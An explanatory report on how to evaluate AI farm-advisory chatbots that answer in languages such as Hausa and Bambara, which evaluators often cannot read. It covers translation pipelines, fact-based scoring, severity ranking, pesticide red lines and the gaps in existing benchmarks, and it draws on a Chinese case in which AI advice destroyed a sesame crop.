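# Checking AI farm advice in languages its evaluators cannot read

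## How farm advisory chatbots work and why they are hard to check

AI farm advisory systems are chatbots and phone services that answer farmers' questions about crops, livestock, weather and prices. A large language model (LLM), software trained on huge quantities of text to generate new text, writes the answer, which the farmer reads on a phone or listens to. Non-profits and companies have been building these services in Africa and South Asia since about 2023, largely because human advisers are scarce. Kenya has fewer than one extension agent (a farm adviser, usually employed by the government) for every 1,000 farmers, according to *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026), which describes five trial services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar.

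A farmer in northern Nigeria might ask such a service a question in Hausa, and a farmer in Mali might ask in Bambara. The evaluator responsible for the quality of the reply may be a programme officer at a foundation, a product manager or a civil servant, and often cannot read the farmer's language. A reply that gives the right dose of a pesticide and one that gives ten times that dose would look much the same to such an evaluator.

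How hard a chatbot is to check depends on its design. Some designs produce English text as an intermediate step, which an English-speaking evaluator can at least inspect, but others produce no English at all.

### One question, seven steps

Collis and colleagues follow one question through the design their five services share. The rains are late in Embu County, Kenya, and a bean farmer phones the service to ask, in Swahili, when she should plant. Speech recognition software (ASR) turns her recording into Swahili text, and machine translation (MT) turns that text into English. A sorting module identifies it as a question about beans that depends on the weather, and requests a forecast from an outside provider. The LLM receives the question and the forecast, finds planting advice and crop calendars for Kenyan beans in the service's document collection, and writes a reply in English. The MT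 software translates the reply into Swahili, a text-to-speech model reads it aloud, and the farmer hears it five to eight seconds later.

| Step | What comes out | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | The question as text | Swahili |
| Translation | The question again | English |
| Sorting and weather lookup | Crop, topic, forecast | English |
| Retrieval | Passages from farming guides | Mostly English |
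| Generation | A draft reply | English |
| Translation back | The final text | Swahili |
| Speech synthesis | The audio the farmer hears | Swahili |

An evaluator who reads only English can inspect the middle of this chain and neither of its ends.

Most of what the evaluator can use is in the middle of this process, where the system fetches documents before answering. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works in the chatbot of that name, which the non-profit Digital Green runs in several countries and offers in Hausa, among other languages. Before farmers ask anything, software cuts manuals, research papers and video transcripts into short passages. It converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that places it close to passages with similar meanings. When a question arrives, the system rephrases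 it using the conversation so far and splits a complicated question into simpler ones. It then searches for matching passages, ranks them by relevance, and gives the best ones to the LLM to write from.

RAG makes answers easier to check because it leaves what Collis and colleagues call a "paper trail". If the draft tells a rice farmer to apply 60 kg of urea per hectare, the evaluator can open the stored passages and see whether the figure is there. Collis and colleagues also warn that RAG "is not a full safety mechanism". The search can return the wrong passage, and the LLM can add something that no passage contains.

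The documents themselves are a further weakness. Most good farming material exists only in English, and much of it comes from outside the farmer's district, so a reply can match its source word for word and still be wrong for the farmer's field. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Digital Green, notes that sound recommendations for rice pests in Bihar differ substantially from those in Western Kenya because the pests and regulations are different.

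### Through English, or directly

An English-pivot system translates the question into English, answers it in English and translates the answer back. The design is common. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) presents a WhatsApp adviser that handles Urdu, Punjabi and Sindhi this way, on the grounds that multilingual models often reason more reliably in English. The Bengali farm adviser in *Cost-Efficient Cross-Lingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) uses the same design, which the paper calls a "sandwich" of translation, retrieval and translation.

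Alternatively, the model can read the farmer's own words and reply in the same language. Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues compared the two approaches for Farmer.Chat and found that direct replies were worse than replies that went through English. They made that comparison in 2024 on a system running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it is now dated. Collis and colleagues report that newer models can translate and reason in one step for languages such as Swahili and Hindi, but have improved on only some tasks in some smaller languages.

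Developers also have a practical reason to work directly in the farmer's language. A voice service on the pivot design has to call at least four models in turn, and all five trial services struggled to keep the wait consistently below five seconds. Merging the steps may shorten the wait, but it would also remove the English draft. A model that takes in speech and returns speech may leave no text at all unless the developer arranges for a transcript. Evaluators may also no longer be able to read the retrieved passages. For example, Viamo and Sahaj, two partners in the Kenyan trials, built a multilingual RAG system so that they could draw on farming material in Swahili.

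An evaluator cannot reliably check a direct system's answer by putting the same question to the model in English and judging that answer instead, because the model generates each answer separately from the words it is given. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes an example from law, with a model called AfriqueQwen. Asked in English whether a business can sue a competitor for defamation online, the model began to explain what defamation is and what a claimant has to show. Asked in Hausa, it began with the remark that expert advisers can help protect a business. A second Hausa wording of the question produced another opening, that it depends on what happened. This example shows that a good English answer does not guarantee a good Hausa one, but it cannot measure how often this occurs or how large the gap would be for farming questions.

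A chatbot prompted directly in Bambara may not even reply in Bambara. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in a range of African languages and used language-identification software to check whether it replied in the same language. Bambara was among the languages in which it often failed or fell back on English. An English reader would notice this failure, but the test did not measure whether the replies were accurate.

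The pivot design gives the evaluator more to examine, but the farmer doesn't hear the English draft, and errors can enter before it is written. Collis and colleagues describe a Hindi speaker who said "mushroom", pronounced roughly "mushraum". The software transcribed it as a similar-sounding Hindi word, which it then translated as "mosquitoes". It searched for information on mosquitoes, and the farmer got an irrelevant reply. In the English record, an error like this can look like a sensible question with a sensible answer. The same team found that leading translation systems confused some Hindi spellings of "paddy" with a word for money.

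Errors can also enter after the English draft is written. Suppose the draft tells a farmer not to spray within 14 days of harvest, and the translation drops the "not". The English record is still correct, but the farmer hears the opposite. A bad draft is therefore strong evidence of a bad answer, but a good draft is much weaker evidence of a good one. The error rate of the speech and translation steps varies widely between languages, and an evaluator has to measure it separately.

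### Hallucination, overconfidence and harm

People who worry about these systems tend to run three different faults together, and each calls for its own kind of check.

A hallucination is a claim the model makes with no support in its sources or in fact. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues mention fabricated recommendations that lead to incorrect pesticide doses, wrong planting times and misidentified diseases. A spraying dose that appears in no manual and on no label would be a clear example.

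Overconfidence means stating answers with more certainty than their accuracy warrants. Maize leaves can turn yellow because of a nitrogen shortage, waterlogged soil or disease. If a farmer mentions only yellow leaves and the chatbot gives nitrogen shortage as a definite diagnosis, the answer is overconfident even if it turns out to be correct. Overconfidence is easiest to see across many answers, such as when a chatbot sounds certain every time but is right only six times in ten.

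Advice is harmful if following it could injure people or animals, or cause serious loss of crops or money. Recommending a banned pesticide is one example. A reply can also be harmful because of what it omits, for instance if it gives the correct dose of a dangerous chemical but no safety instructions. Digital Green's reviewers flag and exclude both kinds of answer.

An answer can have any one of these faults without the others. If a model credits a common bean variety to a research station that does not exist, that is a hallucination, but the farmer plants the same beans and loses nothing. Now suppose the document collection contains an old manual recommending a pesticide that the government has since banned. If the model repeats the manual accurately and adds that the farmer should ask a local dealer first, the advice is harmful, even though it is not invented or especially confident. The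 maize diagnosis, if it happens to be right, is only overconfident.

Comparing the reply with the retrieved passages will catch many inventions but will miss the banned pesticide. Looking for words like "perhaps" helps an evaluator judge the tone, but not whether the dose is correct. A reply can also avoid all three faults by being too vague to use. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues contrast "apply fertilizer appropriately" with an instruction to apply 120 kg of urea per hectare at 21 and 45 days after transplanting. The vague advice is hard to fault on safety but gives the farmer nothing to act on. The specific instruction is useful, but the model or the translation can get any of its numbers wrong.

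Translation also complicates the definitions. When the word "not" is lost between the English draft and the Hausa audio, the advice is harmful even though the LLM hallucinated nothing.

### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language has little digital text or speech for training and testing AI, however many people speak it. Azime and colleagues examined FineWeb2, a large collection of web text for training multilingual models. It holds more than four billion non-English documents. Russian accounts for 13.3% of them, French for about 7%, and all African languages together for less than 0.5%.

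Models do worse in languages with little available text. For 14 African languages, the same team compared the amount of text in FineWeb2 with GPT-4o's performance relative to English. The rank correlation was 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. These figures are rough because they cover so few languages, and the team treats them with caution. The shortage of text also makes answers harder to check, because the software an evaluator might use, especially translation tools, was trained on the same limited text.

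Hausa and Bambara are at different points on this scale. Azime and colleagues sorted African languages by how ready they are for inclusion in AI safety benchmarks, based on available text, translation quality, number of speakers and whether a country where people speak the language has a national AI policy. Hausa was in the top group, "fully ready", along with Swahili. Bambara was in the third of four groups, "emerging", along with Gikuyu, a major language of central Kenya. "Fully ready" means that the conditions exist to build a safety test in Hausa, not that anyone has found a Hausa chatbot to be safe.

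Hausa has about 58 million first-language speakers and 36 million second-language speakers, mostly in Nigeria and Niger. Its main script is boko, a Latin alphabet, but an older Arabic-based script, ajami, survives in Islamic schools and some media. According to the *Hausa Factsheet* (2019) from CLEAR Global, a language-access non-profit, people whose only schooling was in a madrassa may read ajami but not boko. A text message in standard written Hausa, which uses boko, is of little use to them.

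Many people in the region read neither. The factsheet gives 2010 literacy rates of 40.5% in Adamawa, 26.6% in Yobe and 14.5% in Borno, three states in northeast Nigeria. The figures are old and cover all residents, whatever language they speak at home. Hausa is also far from universal there, so a farmer who calls a Hausa service in Borno may well be speaking a second language. According to CLEAR Global's *From words to impact* (2025), an evaluation of its Nigerian programme, aid organisations that moved beyond Hausa to Kanuri, Fulfulde and several other languages raised the share of affected people they could reach in their primary language from 31% to potentially 83%.

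Bambara has fewer speakers and is written much less. In *Bayelemabaga*, Tapo, Assogba and colleagues (2025) put the number of speakers at 15 to 18 million, mainly in Mali, and describe three competing writing systems: Latin, N'ko and an Arabic-based script. Bambara is also tonal, so pitch can distinguish two words with the same letters, but printed texts mark tone inconsistently. Leventhal, who founded the Malian AI laboratory RobotsMali, regards the written form as standardised and sees the problem as too few people being able to read Bambara and even fewer being able to write it. The two accounts are compatible, because a standard exists but texts often ignore it. Tapo and colleagues therefore had to bring together a dozen language experts to agree on a spelling before they could assemble their data.

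One collection contains 46,976 pairs of Bambara and French sentences, and its compilers describe it as the most extensive curated collection for translating Bambara. The sentences come from short stories, news, dictionaries, the Bible and the Quran, among other sources. Because the pairs are with French, they help an evaluator who works in English less than the total suggests.

Mali's 2022 census suggests that few Malians could read a Bambara reply on a screen. INSTAT, the national statistics institute, asked people whether they could read and write in any language, but did not test them. Among those aged 15 and over, 34.6% said yes, and in rural areas 22.2% did. Of the people who said yes, 70.3% were literate in French and only 19.9% in one of Mali's national languages. Multiplying 34.6% by 19.9% gives roughly 7% of adults who can read any national language, and Bambara is just one of the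 thirteen that Diawara (2023) lists as officially recognised. A farm service for rural Mali therefore has to give its advice as speech, and an evaluator who has someone check its written output is checking a version that most farmers will not see.

### Who does the checking, and in what language

The five trial services in Kenya and Bihar show who is usually involved. The Gates Foundation paid for the programme, and GIZ, Germany's development agency, ran it with support from CLEAR Global. Groups of non-profits, research institutes and technology firms built the services. They included Digital Green, the International Rice Research Institute and Safaricom's farm business DigiFarm. Several of these organisations had staff or partners who speak Swahili or Hindi, and Collis and colleagues say that having native speakers on the team greatly speeds up development.

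Much of the formal testing still happened in English. Agronomists in Kenya and India helped the programme compile 114 questions and reference answers, all in English. Reference answers are written or approved by experts and used for comparison. Digital Green's larger set for Bihar, which had 5,000 question-and-answer pairs as of April 2025, is in English and Hindi, and Singh, Ganesh and colleagues describe expert reviewers who are bilingual in the same two languages. This allows direct checks of replies in Hindi, but not in Bhojpuri, which many farmers in Bihar speak, or in Gikuyu. The teams also had the most trouble getting the software to work in Bhojpuri and Gikuyu.

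The companies that supply the underlying models train one model for many countries and uses. Azime and colleagues note that most research on AI safety has concentrated on English. A developer who licenses a model for a Hausa service cannot assume that the supplier has tested it on pesticide questions in Hausa.

Governments are the remaining group, and they have good reason to look closely because bad advice can cost a farmer a season's income. In Mali, according to Leventhal, French is practically the only written language, although most Malians do not speak it. Unlike a foreign funder, an official in Bamako may have spoken Bambara from childhood and understand every word of the audio reply, but still be unable to read through a thousand written ones.

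## Deciding what counts as a wrong or harmful answer

Before anyone reviews the replies, someone has to define what makes a reply wrong. Evaluators who cannot read Hausa or Bambara can participate fully in this step, because agronomists can write the standard in English or French. The step is harder than it sounds, as a crop loss in China shows.

In July 2026 a 67-year-old farmer named Wu, from Chuzhou in Anhui province, asked an AI app how to clear weeds and insects from his sesame by drone. According to Guiyang Evening News' *67岁男子误信AI喷农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜之间全枯萎，日常安排几乎事事请教AI* (2026), the app recommended two insecticides and two herbicides, haloxyfop-P-methyl and fomesafen. Wu sprayed the mixture over 150 mu, about 10 hectares, and by the next day the sesame was dying faster than the weeds. Agricultural technicians blamed the fomesafen, a soybean herbicide that kills broadleaf plants. The Asia Business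 Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds* cites a Chinese media estimate that the loss was around 150,000 yuan. Wu had followed the app's advice for about a year with good results, and had overlooked an on-screen notice that answers might contain errors.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654* records the case and notes that nobody has publicly confirmed which AI product was involved. It is one farmer's loss, regardless of how many outlets covered it, so it doesn't show how often such advice occurs. It does show how a sensible-looking standard can fail. The mistake was recommending fomesafen for this farmer's crop. Chinese farmers use fomesafen on soybeans, so a reviewer with a list of banned pesticides could have passed the plan. A reviewer who checked only that each chemical was real and killed weeds would also have passed it.

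### Starting from what farmers ask

Agronomists chose some of the 114 test questions for the AIEP initiative, the programme behind the five trial services in Kenya and Bihar. Collis and colleagues took the rest from common questions among the 28,896 that users had asked the services. The agronomists then wrote a reference answer to each test question. Including users' questions makes the test reflect what farmers want to know, and agronomists can add questions that matter even if few people ask them.

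Logs leave out farmers who have never used the service. For *KrishokChat*, a Bengali test set for farm advice in Bangladesh, Reza, Nimi and Shahid (2026) interviewed smallholders in two districts. They asked each one for the question they would otherwise take to an extension officer, which produced 300 questions. Another 700 came from Facebook groups and a farming website. *KrishokTech* (2026), a Bengali AI farm adviser, was tested on 200 questions, half of them from Facebook. Facebook questions are easy to collect, but they favour farmers who can read and write, and in rural Mali that would exclude most of the people the service is for.

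If a voice service logs only the software's transcripts, any recognition errors carry over into the test. The Hindi speaker's question about mushrooms would appear in the test as a question about mosquitoes, and the reference answer would deal with mosquitoes too. The evaluator should therefore keep the recordings and have a native speaker listen to those used in the test.

Sampling by popularity can also miss dangerous questions. At Digital Green, about 20% of question types account for 70% of the volume, according to Singh and colleagues, so a modest number of questions can cover most of what farmers ask. Digital Green also gives priority to unusual questions, those where the model has low confidence and those that reviewers have flagged before. None of these criteria directly measures danger, so a rare question about a highly toxic insecticide could easily be left out. *Where Does Retrieval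 Fail?* (2026), a Bengali test of document search, reserved 200 of its 1,000 questions for safety. An evaluator who does the same should report those results separately, because a test set with extra pesticide questions will not give the service's overall error rate.

### When there is no single right answer

Collis and colleagues found it difficult to write non-trivial questions with one correct answer in every context. The right amount of fertilizer depends on the soil, the previous crop and what the farmer has already applied. The right product depends on what the farmer can find and afford, which may depend on a government support scheme.

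In its spring plant-protection notes, *2025年春耕备耕植保工作要点*, the Department of Agriculture and Rural Affairs in Heilongjiang, northeast China, advises against planting maize, rice, potatoes or vegetables within a year of a high dose of fomesafen, the herbicide in Wu's mixture. For imazethapyr, another herbicide, the wait is one year before sunflowers and four years before sugar beet. If a farmer there asks "Can I plant maize on this field?" without mentioning which herbicides were used, how much or when, the right answer might be yes or no.

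Experts disagree over such questions too. For *Where Does Retrieval Fail?*, three annotators independently matched 400 questions adapted from farmers' queries to the source that answered each one. They reached no majority on 100 of them, perhaps because the question was ambiguous or because several sources would do. The team left these out of its retrieval test. That is reasonable for comparing search software, but an evaluator who does the same will test the advisory system only on questions that experts find clear, although farmers will also ask it unclear ones.

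It is better to keep the unclear questions and change the form of the reference answer. Agronomists can write the condition into the answer, such as planting maize only if the field has had no high dose of fomesafen in the past year. They can also make a follow-up question the correct answer. Reza and colleagues did this for 16,896 items, in which the right response is to ask for the most informative of six possible missing details. For the maize plant with yellow leaves, the reference answer might be to ask whether the soil is waterlogged.

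The AIEP team also tried multiple-choice questions, which are much easier to mark but less like what farmers ask. For the open questions, agronomists rated replies from several LLMs on factual correctness, comprehensiveness, relevance, actionability and intelligibility. They gave all the models high marks, with no statistically significant differences between them, and an LLM judge's ratings were broadly similar. Either the models were about equally good, or 114 questions and five broad ratings were not enough to tell them apart. Outsiders cannot settle this with the same questions, because the programme keeps them private to prevent them from entering the training data of future models.

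### Splitting answers into facts

Digital Green's method, DG-EVAL, replaces broad ratings with a count of facts. Singh and colleagues began with 11,966 reference answers for Bihar and used an LLM to break each into "Golden Facts", single recommendations that a person can check individually. In one of their examples, the advice to apply neem oil at 3 ml per litre, in the early morning, every seven days, during flowering becomes four facts: the dose, the time of day, the interval and the growth stage. The software discards greetings, opinions and disclaimers, merges facts that differ only in wording, and looks for conflicts. Serious conflicts go back to the experts. This process produced 110,723 facts, or 9.23 per answer.

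To test a chatbot, DG-EVAL splits its reply in the same way and matches the two lists by meaning. "Three weeks after transplanting" matches "21 days after transplanting". "Apply urea after transplanting" does not match a fact that gives 60 kg per hectare at 21 days, because the quantity and the date are missing. Three scores follow:

- Recall is the share of the reference facts that appear in the reply.
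- Precision is the share of the reply's claims that appear in the reference.
- F1 combines them: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

These definitions are less firm than they look because the scores depend on how finely someone splits the text into facts. Singh and colleagues treat "60 kg of urea at 21 days" as one fact in one example but separate the quantity from the timing in another. A reply with the right quantity and the wrong day would score zero out of one if these count as one fact, and one out of two if they count separately. Fine splitting can also hide the kind of error that made Wu lose his crop. "Fomesafen controls broadleaf weeds" is true on its own but becomes dangerous when the crop is sesame. Every fact about a chemical should therefore name the crop.

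Low precision does not always mean that a reply is wrong, because a correct claim that the agronomists left out counts against the chatbot as much as an invented one. Short replies score lower on recall, which is a problem for a phone service because callers don't want to listen to nine recommendations in a row. Agronomists can reduce this problem by marking which facts a reply must include and which are optional.

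### What DG-EVAL found in Bihar

Singh and colleagues held back 1,197 questions for testing. They compared ordinary models with versions they had fine-tuned (trained further) on Golden Facts. The selected results below show the main pattern.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini, fine-tuned on 12,000 expert-checked examples | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
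| GPT-4o | 28.5% | 64.9% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 130,000 mixed examples | 58.7% | 54.9% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.1% | 56.2% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.4% | 94.2% | 23.5% |

All of these models date from 2024, so the figures are no guide to what a current model would score. The experiments also used questions in English, so they don't show how the same systems would do in Hindi, let alone Hausa.

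The results still help explain the scores. Llama 3 8B has by far the highest precision because it made very few claims, so an evaluator who looked only at precision would choose the system that tells farmers the least. Fine-tuning nearly doubled GPT-4o Mini's recall, but some of that gain may come from learning which points Digital Green's experts like to include, since the training and test answers came from the same pool. In a blind comparison of the two versions, agronomists did prefer the fine-tuned one in 203 of 308 cases, though they could not declare a tie, which may have inflated the margin.

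The choice of reference can even reverse the result. Singh and colleagues scored the same two versions of GPT-4o Mini with FActScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia, and the score fell slightly with fine-tuning, from 0.72 to 0.68. Wikipedia has little information on pesticide doses for rice in Bihar. The fine-tuned model may also have made more claims that nobody could verify from general sources. In either case, developers relying on an off-the-shelf accuracy score would have favoured the version that agronomists liked less.

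### Equal scores, unequal danger

Suppose a farmer asks about brown planthopper, a rice pest, and the reference answer has nine facts. One is the dose, 0.5 ml of a particular imidacloprid insecticide per litre of water. The chatbot's reply makes six claims, four of which match the reference. Recall is 4 ÷ 9, or 44%, precision is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%, and F1 is 53%.

All three scores stay the same however harmful the two unmatched claims are. If they are instructions to write down the spraying date and rinse the sprayer afterwards, the reply is incomplete but harmless. If one of them instead gives the dose as 5 ml per litre, the farmer will spray at ten times the recommended strength.

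DG-EVAL has a separate check for this, called contradiction detection. An LLM compares the reply with the reference and looks for conflicting numbers, opposite instructions and incompatible methods. Digital Green gives the tenfold overdose as one example of what the check should catch. But the rules measure how far apart two statements are and take little account of the harm a farmer could suffer by acting on the wrong one. Any two number ranges that do not overlap count as a high-severity contradiction, so a small error in plant spacing could get the same label as the overdose.

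A more serious gap comes from the rule that a different method for the same goal is not a contradiction. The rule is reasonable because a farmer can often control a pest in several ways, but it can let advice to use a banned pesticide pass if the reference never mentions that pesticide. If the reference answer for Wu's field had recommended weeding by hand, fomesafen might have counted as an acceptable alternative.

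The check has also been run on too few questions to tell systems apart. On 200 pesticide questions, the fine-tuned system, with an added step that rewrote its facts as conversation, produced about three contradictions, compared with about six for the ordinary models. Singh and colleagues call this result preliminary. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.5, meaning that if the systems were equally prone to contradictions, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about half the time. If the true rates were 1.5% and 3%, an evaluator would need roughly 1,500 questions per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

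### Ranking errors by consequence

Many evaluations rate severity by asking an expert for a mark from 1 to 5. The rubric in *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026), a Chinese evaluation protocol, uses a single safety mark for unsafe doses, illegal pesticides, misleading diagnoses and absolute promises. Such marks are quick to collect, but averaging them can hide serious errors. In the Netherlands, Gupta's *WP4 — AI for Local-Language Farm Advisory* (2025) reports one expert's marks on nine questions. A small model without document retrieval averaged 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy, even though it invented a cereal called "African catfish millet" and cited papers that do not exist.

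*PRBench* (2025), which covers law and finance, offers a better pattern. Experts write yes-or-no criteria that each test one thing, then assign each criterion a weight and one of six severity levels, from "Critically Important" to "Critically Detrimental". The detrimental criteria, which a list of Golden Facts lacks, let an agronomist also record what a good reply must not contain, such as advice to spray fomesafen over a whole sesame field.

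For a farm service, a ranking might look like this:

| Error | Example | Likely consequence | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned product, or one not approved for the crop | Fomesafen over a whole sesame field | Poisoning or a lost crop | Fail the reply |
| Dose far too high | 5 ml per litre where the label allows 0.5 ml | Damaged crop, contamination, risk to the person spraying | Fail the reply |
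| Missing safety interval | No instruction to wait 14 days before harvest | Pesticide residue in food | Fail the reply |
| Wrong planting date | Beans sown weeks before the rains | Lost seed, possibly a lost season | Severe |
| Dose too low | Half the recommended insecticide | Surviving pests, wasted money | Moderate |
| Vague advice | "Apply fertilizer appropriately" | No benefit from asking | Mild |

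Local agronomists should debate how to rank errors by severity before testing starts. A wrong planting date may do more damage than a modest pesticide overdose to a family that can't afford to buy seed again.

Vague advice was a main complaint about the first chatbots. Koo's *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?* describes an early test of ChatGPT in Nigeria, using questions about weeds in cassava. Some replies ignored the crop's growth stage, and others recommended materials that farmers might not be able to afford. Koo judged the replies "not technically inaccurate, but not particularly helpful". The models in that test are now outdated, but a list of wrong or harmful answers still needs to include unhelpful advice of this kind.

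After ranking the errors, the evaluator can weight them. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice from AI, uses weights of 1, 8 and 24 for mild, moderate and severe harm in a modified F1 score. A simplified version for the planthopper reply gives the overdose a weight of 24 and each of the other five claims a weight of 1, which lowers precision from 67% (4 ÷ 6) to 14% (4 ÷ 29). The medical team chose its weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, so they are not a finding that severe harm is exactly 24 times worse than mild harm.

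Many correct claims can offset even a large weight on a harmful error. A long reply with forty correct claims and the same overdose would have a weighted precision of 40 ÷ 64, or 63%, close to the short reply's unweighted precision, although the farmer would still spray at ten times the right strength.

### Red lines

A red line avoids this problem because no amount of good advice can make up for crossing it. Digital Green has such a rule against banned pesticides, missing safety instructions and gender-insensitive content. Its reviewers apply the rule to the reference data, but recall, precision and F1 do not include it, so an evaluator who wants it in the results has to add it.

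*Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to score replies from a pest advice system in Ghana. A reply gets a 1 for each rule it obeys and a 0 for each rule it breaks, and the evaluator multiplies the results. A reply that names a registered ingredient and suits the crop's growth stage, but omits the waiting time before harvest, scores 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. The average over all replies, called the "policy alignment rate", is therefore the share of replies that break no rules. A separate usefulness score averages items such as the dose, the dilution and the safety instructions, so vague replies still lose marks.

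On 1,240 simulated cases, the system scored 94% on following the rules and 95% on usefulness. When an open-source model replaced it, the rules score was 86%, so about one reply in seven broke at least one rule. Li and colleagues count safety instructions toward usefulness, so a reply that doesn't mention gloves and a mask loses a fraction of a point. The same reply would be rejected under Digital Green's protocol.

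The rules should come from the country's pesticide register and product labels, and should list the crops, doses and waiting times that the authorities allow for each product. A list of banned substances is not enough, as the sesame case shows. The Chinese protocol also forbids recommending off-label doses or unclear mixtures, a rule that might have stopped Wu's plan earlier. The Heilongjiang guidance could supply rules on what must not be planted after a given herbicide, though only for that province.

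Rules also go out of date. Singh and colleagues say that pesticide approvals and pests' resistance to pesticides change every one to three years. In GROW's *Battle of the Bots*, US weed scientists who tested four chatbots suspected that old herbicide labels on the internet had caused some of the errors. One of them pointed out that "only one label – the one on the jug – matters". Each red line should therefore include its source and a review date.

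Software can apply many of these rules, but it misses some violations. KrishokTech's developers tested its dose checker by inserting 118 dosage errors, and the checker missed 4. Evaluators who cannot read the farmer's language can run the same test if a native speaker prepares the errors. Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. KrishokChat's audit extracts every chemical from a reply, converts it to a standard name and compares it with the source. Even when Reza and colleagues gave the models the correct source text, between 4.05% and 7.00% of the replies contained a chemical hallucination, depending on the model.

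Checkers need to convert names when a reply has been translated. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops* relied on a machine-translated report of Wu's case, in which fomesafen became "flusulfasulfaether". A checker that searched for "fomesafen" would have found nothing. Units can change too. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026) turned 150 mu into 150 acres, about six times the true area. The same error in a dose per unit of land would give the farmer about a sixth of the right amount or six times the right amount, depending on the direction of the error. A list of red lines for Hausa or Bambara therefore needs the brand names sold in local markets, farmers' words for each chemical and the units they use to measure land. A native speaker who knows farming has to supply these.

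## What existing benchmarks cover and what they miss

A team building a farm service has to choose a model before it has any replies to mark. The quickest way to narrow the choice is to look up scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed method of marking. An evaluator can read these scores without knowing Hausa, but nobody appears to have published a benchmark for safe farm advice in Hausa, Swahili or Bambara. Existing benchmarks test either African languages or farming, so the evaluator has to judge how far a score in one carries over to the other.

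### General tests in African languages

*IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024) contains parts of three English tests, professionally translated into 17 African languages, including Hausa and Swahili but not Bambara. Models solve school maths problems, decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and answer 500 multiple-choice questions on maths, geography, microeconomics, international law and world facts. The team avoided highly technical subjects, which are very hard to translate because African schools often teach them only in English or French. Agronomy is probably hard to translate for the same reason, so the benchmark lacks the vocabulary a farm service needs most.

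*AfroBench* (2023) adds more tasks, and a reduced version, AfroBench-Lite, covers 14 African languages. Some of its prompts tell the model to reply with the shortest piece of a supplied text that contains the answer, which a model can do well even if it can't write a paragraph of advice. Sahara, the benchmark in *Where Are We?* (Adebara and colleagues, 2025), spans 517 languages, but it pools existing datasets, some of which cover far fewer. Its maths problems cover 15 African languages and its reading test covers 23. The maths and general-knowledge questions come from IrokoBench, so high scores on Sahara and IrokoBench partly reflect the same questions. *Uhura* (2024) has school science questions and a test of truthfulness, both translated from English into six African languages, including Hausa and Swahili.

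Bambara has less coverage. It is one of the languages in FLORES-200, a collection of translated sentences for testing translation software. Azime and colleagues note that other researchers built a topic-sorting test, SIB-200, from the same sentences. Recognising that a Bambara sentence is about health takes much less skill than advising a farmer in Bambara.

Other benchmarks use locally written questions. *Afri-MCQA* (Tonja and colleagues, 2026) collected questions about everyday culture from native speakers of 15 African languages. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) had native speakers write questions about Nigerian population and health statistics. But local authorship doesn't guarantee quality. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) points out that BLEnD, an earlier set meant to reflect daily life, includes a question about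 the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people do not celebrate Thanksgiving.

*AfriGuard* (2026) tests whether models refuse unsafe requests in African languages. Wu's question about weeding sesame was harmless, so refusal was not the issue.

### Farming tests

Most farming tests are in English. The AI AgriBench consortium, led by the University of Illinois, drew its questions from US universities' advisory documents. According to the Center for Digital Agriculture's *Building Trust in AI Agronomy Through Transparent Benchmarking* (2026), more than 20 agronomy professionals reviewed nearly a thousand question-and-answer pairs and kept 416. Three LLMs grade the systems' answers. AI AgriBench's blog post reports that several systems score above 95% for accuracy and over half score above 90%, so the test now barely distinguishes the best models.

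*Towards Large Reasoning Models for Agriculture* (Zaremehrjerdi, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) presents AgReason, a benchmark of 100 open questions that depend on details such as location, soil and weather. The best of 13 models passed 36% of them. A reply passed only if its F1 score against an expert-edited answer was above a threshold. The 95% and the 36% come from different questions, marking rules and generations of models, so the gap between them is weak evidence of how good AI is at agronomy.

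Different tests also share the name AgriBench. AgriBench-13K, from *AgriGPT* (2025), is a separate test with 12,780 items across 13 tasks, and a third AgriBench tests models on pictures as well as text. If a supplier quotes an "AgriBench" score, the evaluator should ask which test it comes from. Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues describe AgXQA, another farming test, as leaning towards factual recall or narrow topics.

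Some Asian tests use farmers' own languages. *AgriEval* (2025) has multiple-choice and open questions in Chinese. *BhashaBench V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) takes farming questions in English and Hindi from Indian government and professional exams. Qwen3-235B scored 91.6% on its agricultural biotechnology questions, but seed science, which farmers are much more likely to ask about, was among the weak areas for models generally. Models also did better in English than in Hindi, though some of that gap may come from the questions themselves, since the benchmark has more than twice as many in English.

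KrishokChat, the Bengali test set, is closest to what an evaluator needs. Its treatment questions require an open answer, and Reza and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the chemical, dose and unit all match the source. Without any documents, the best model, Google's Gemini-2.5-FL, answered 43.6% of them correctly, and the small open model LLaMA-3.1-8B answered 12.4%. Giving Gemini the correct passage raised its score only to 51.7%. Exact matching will reject some acceptable replies, but these scores are still a good reason not to be reassured by 95% on US crops.

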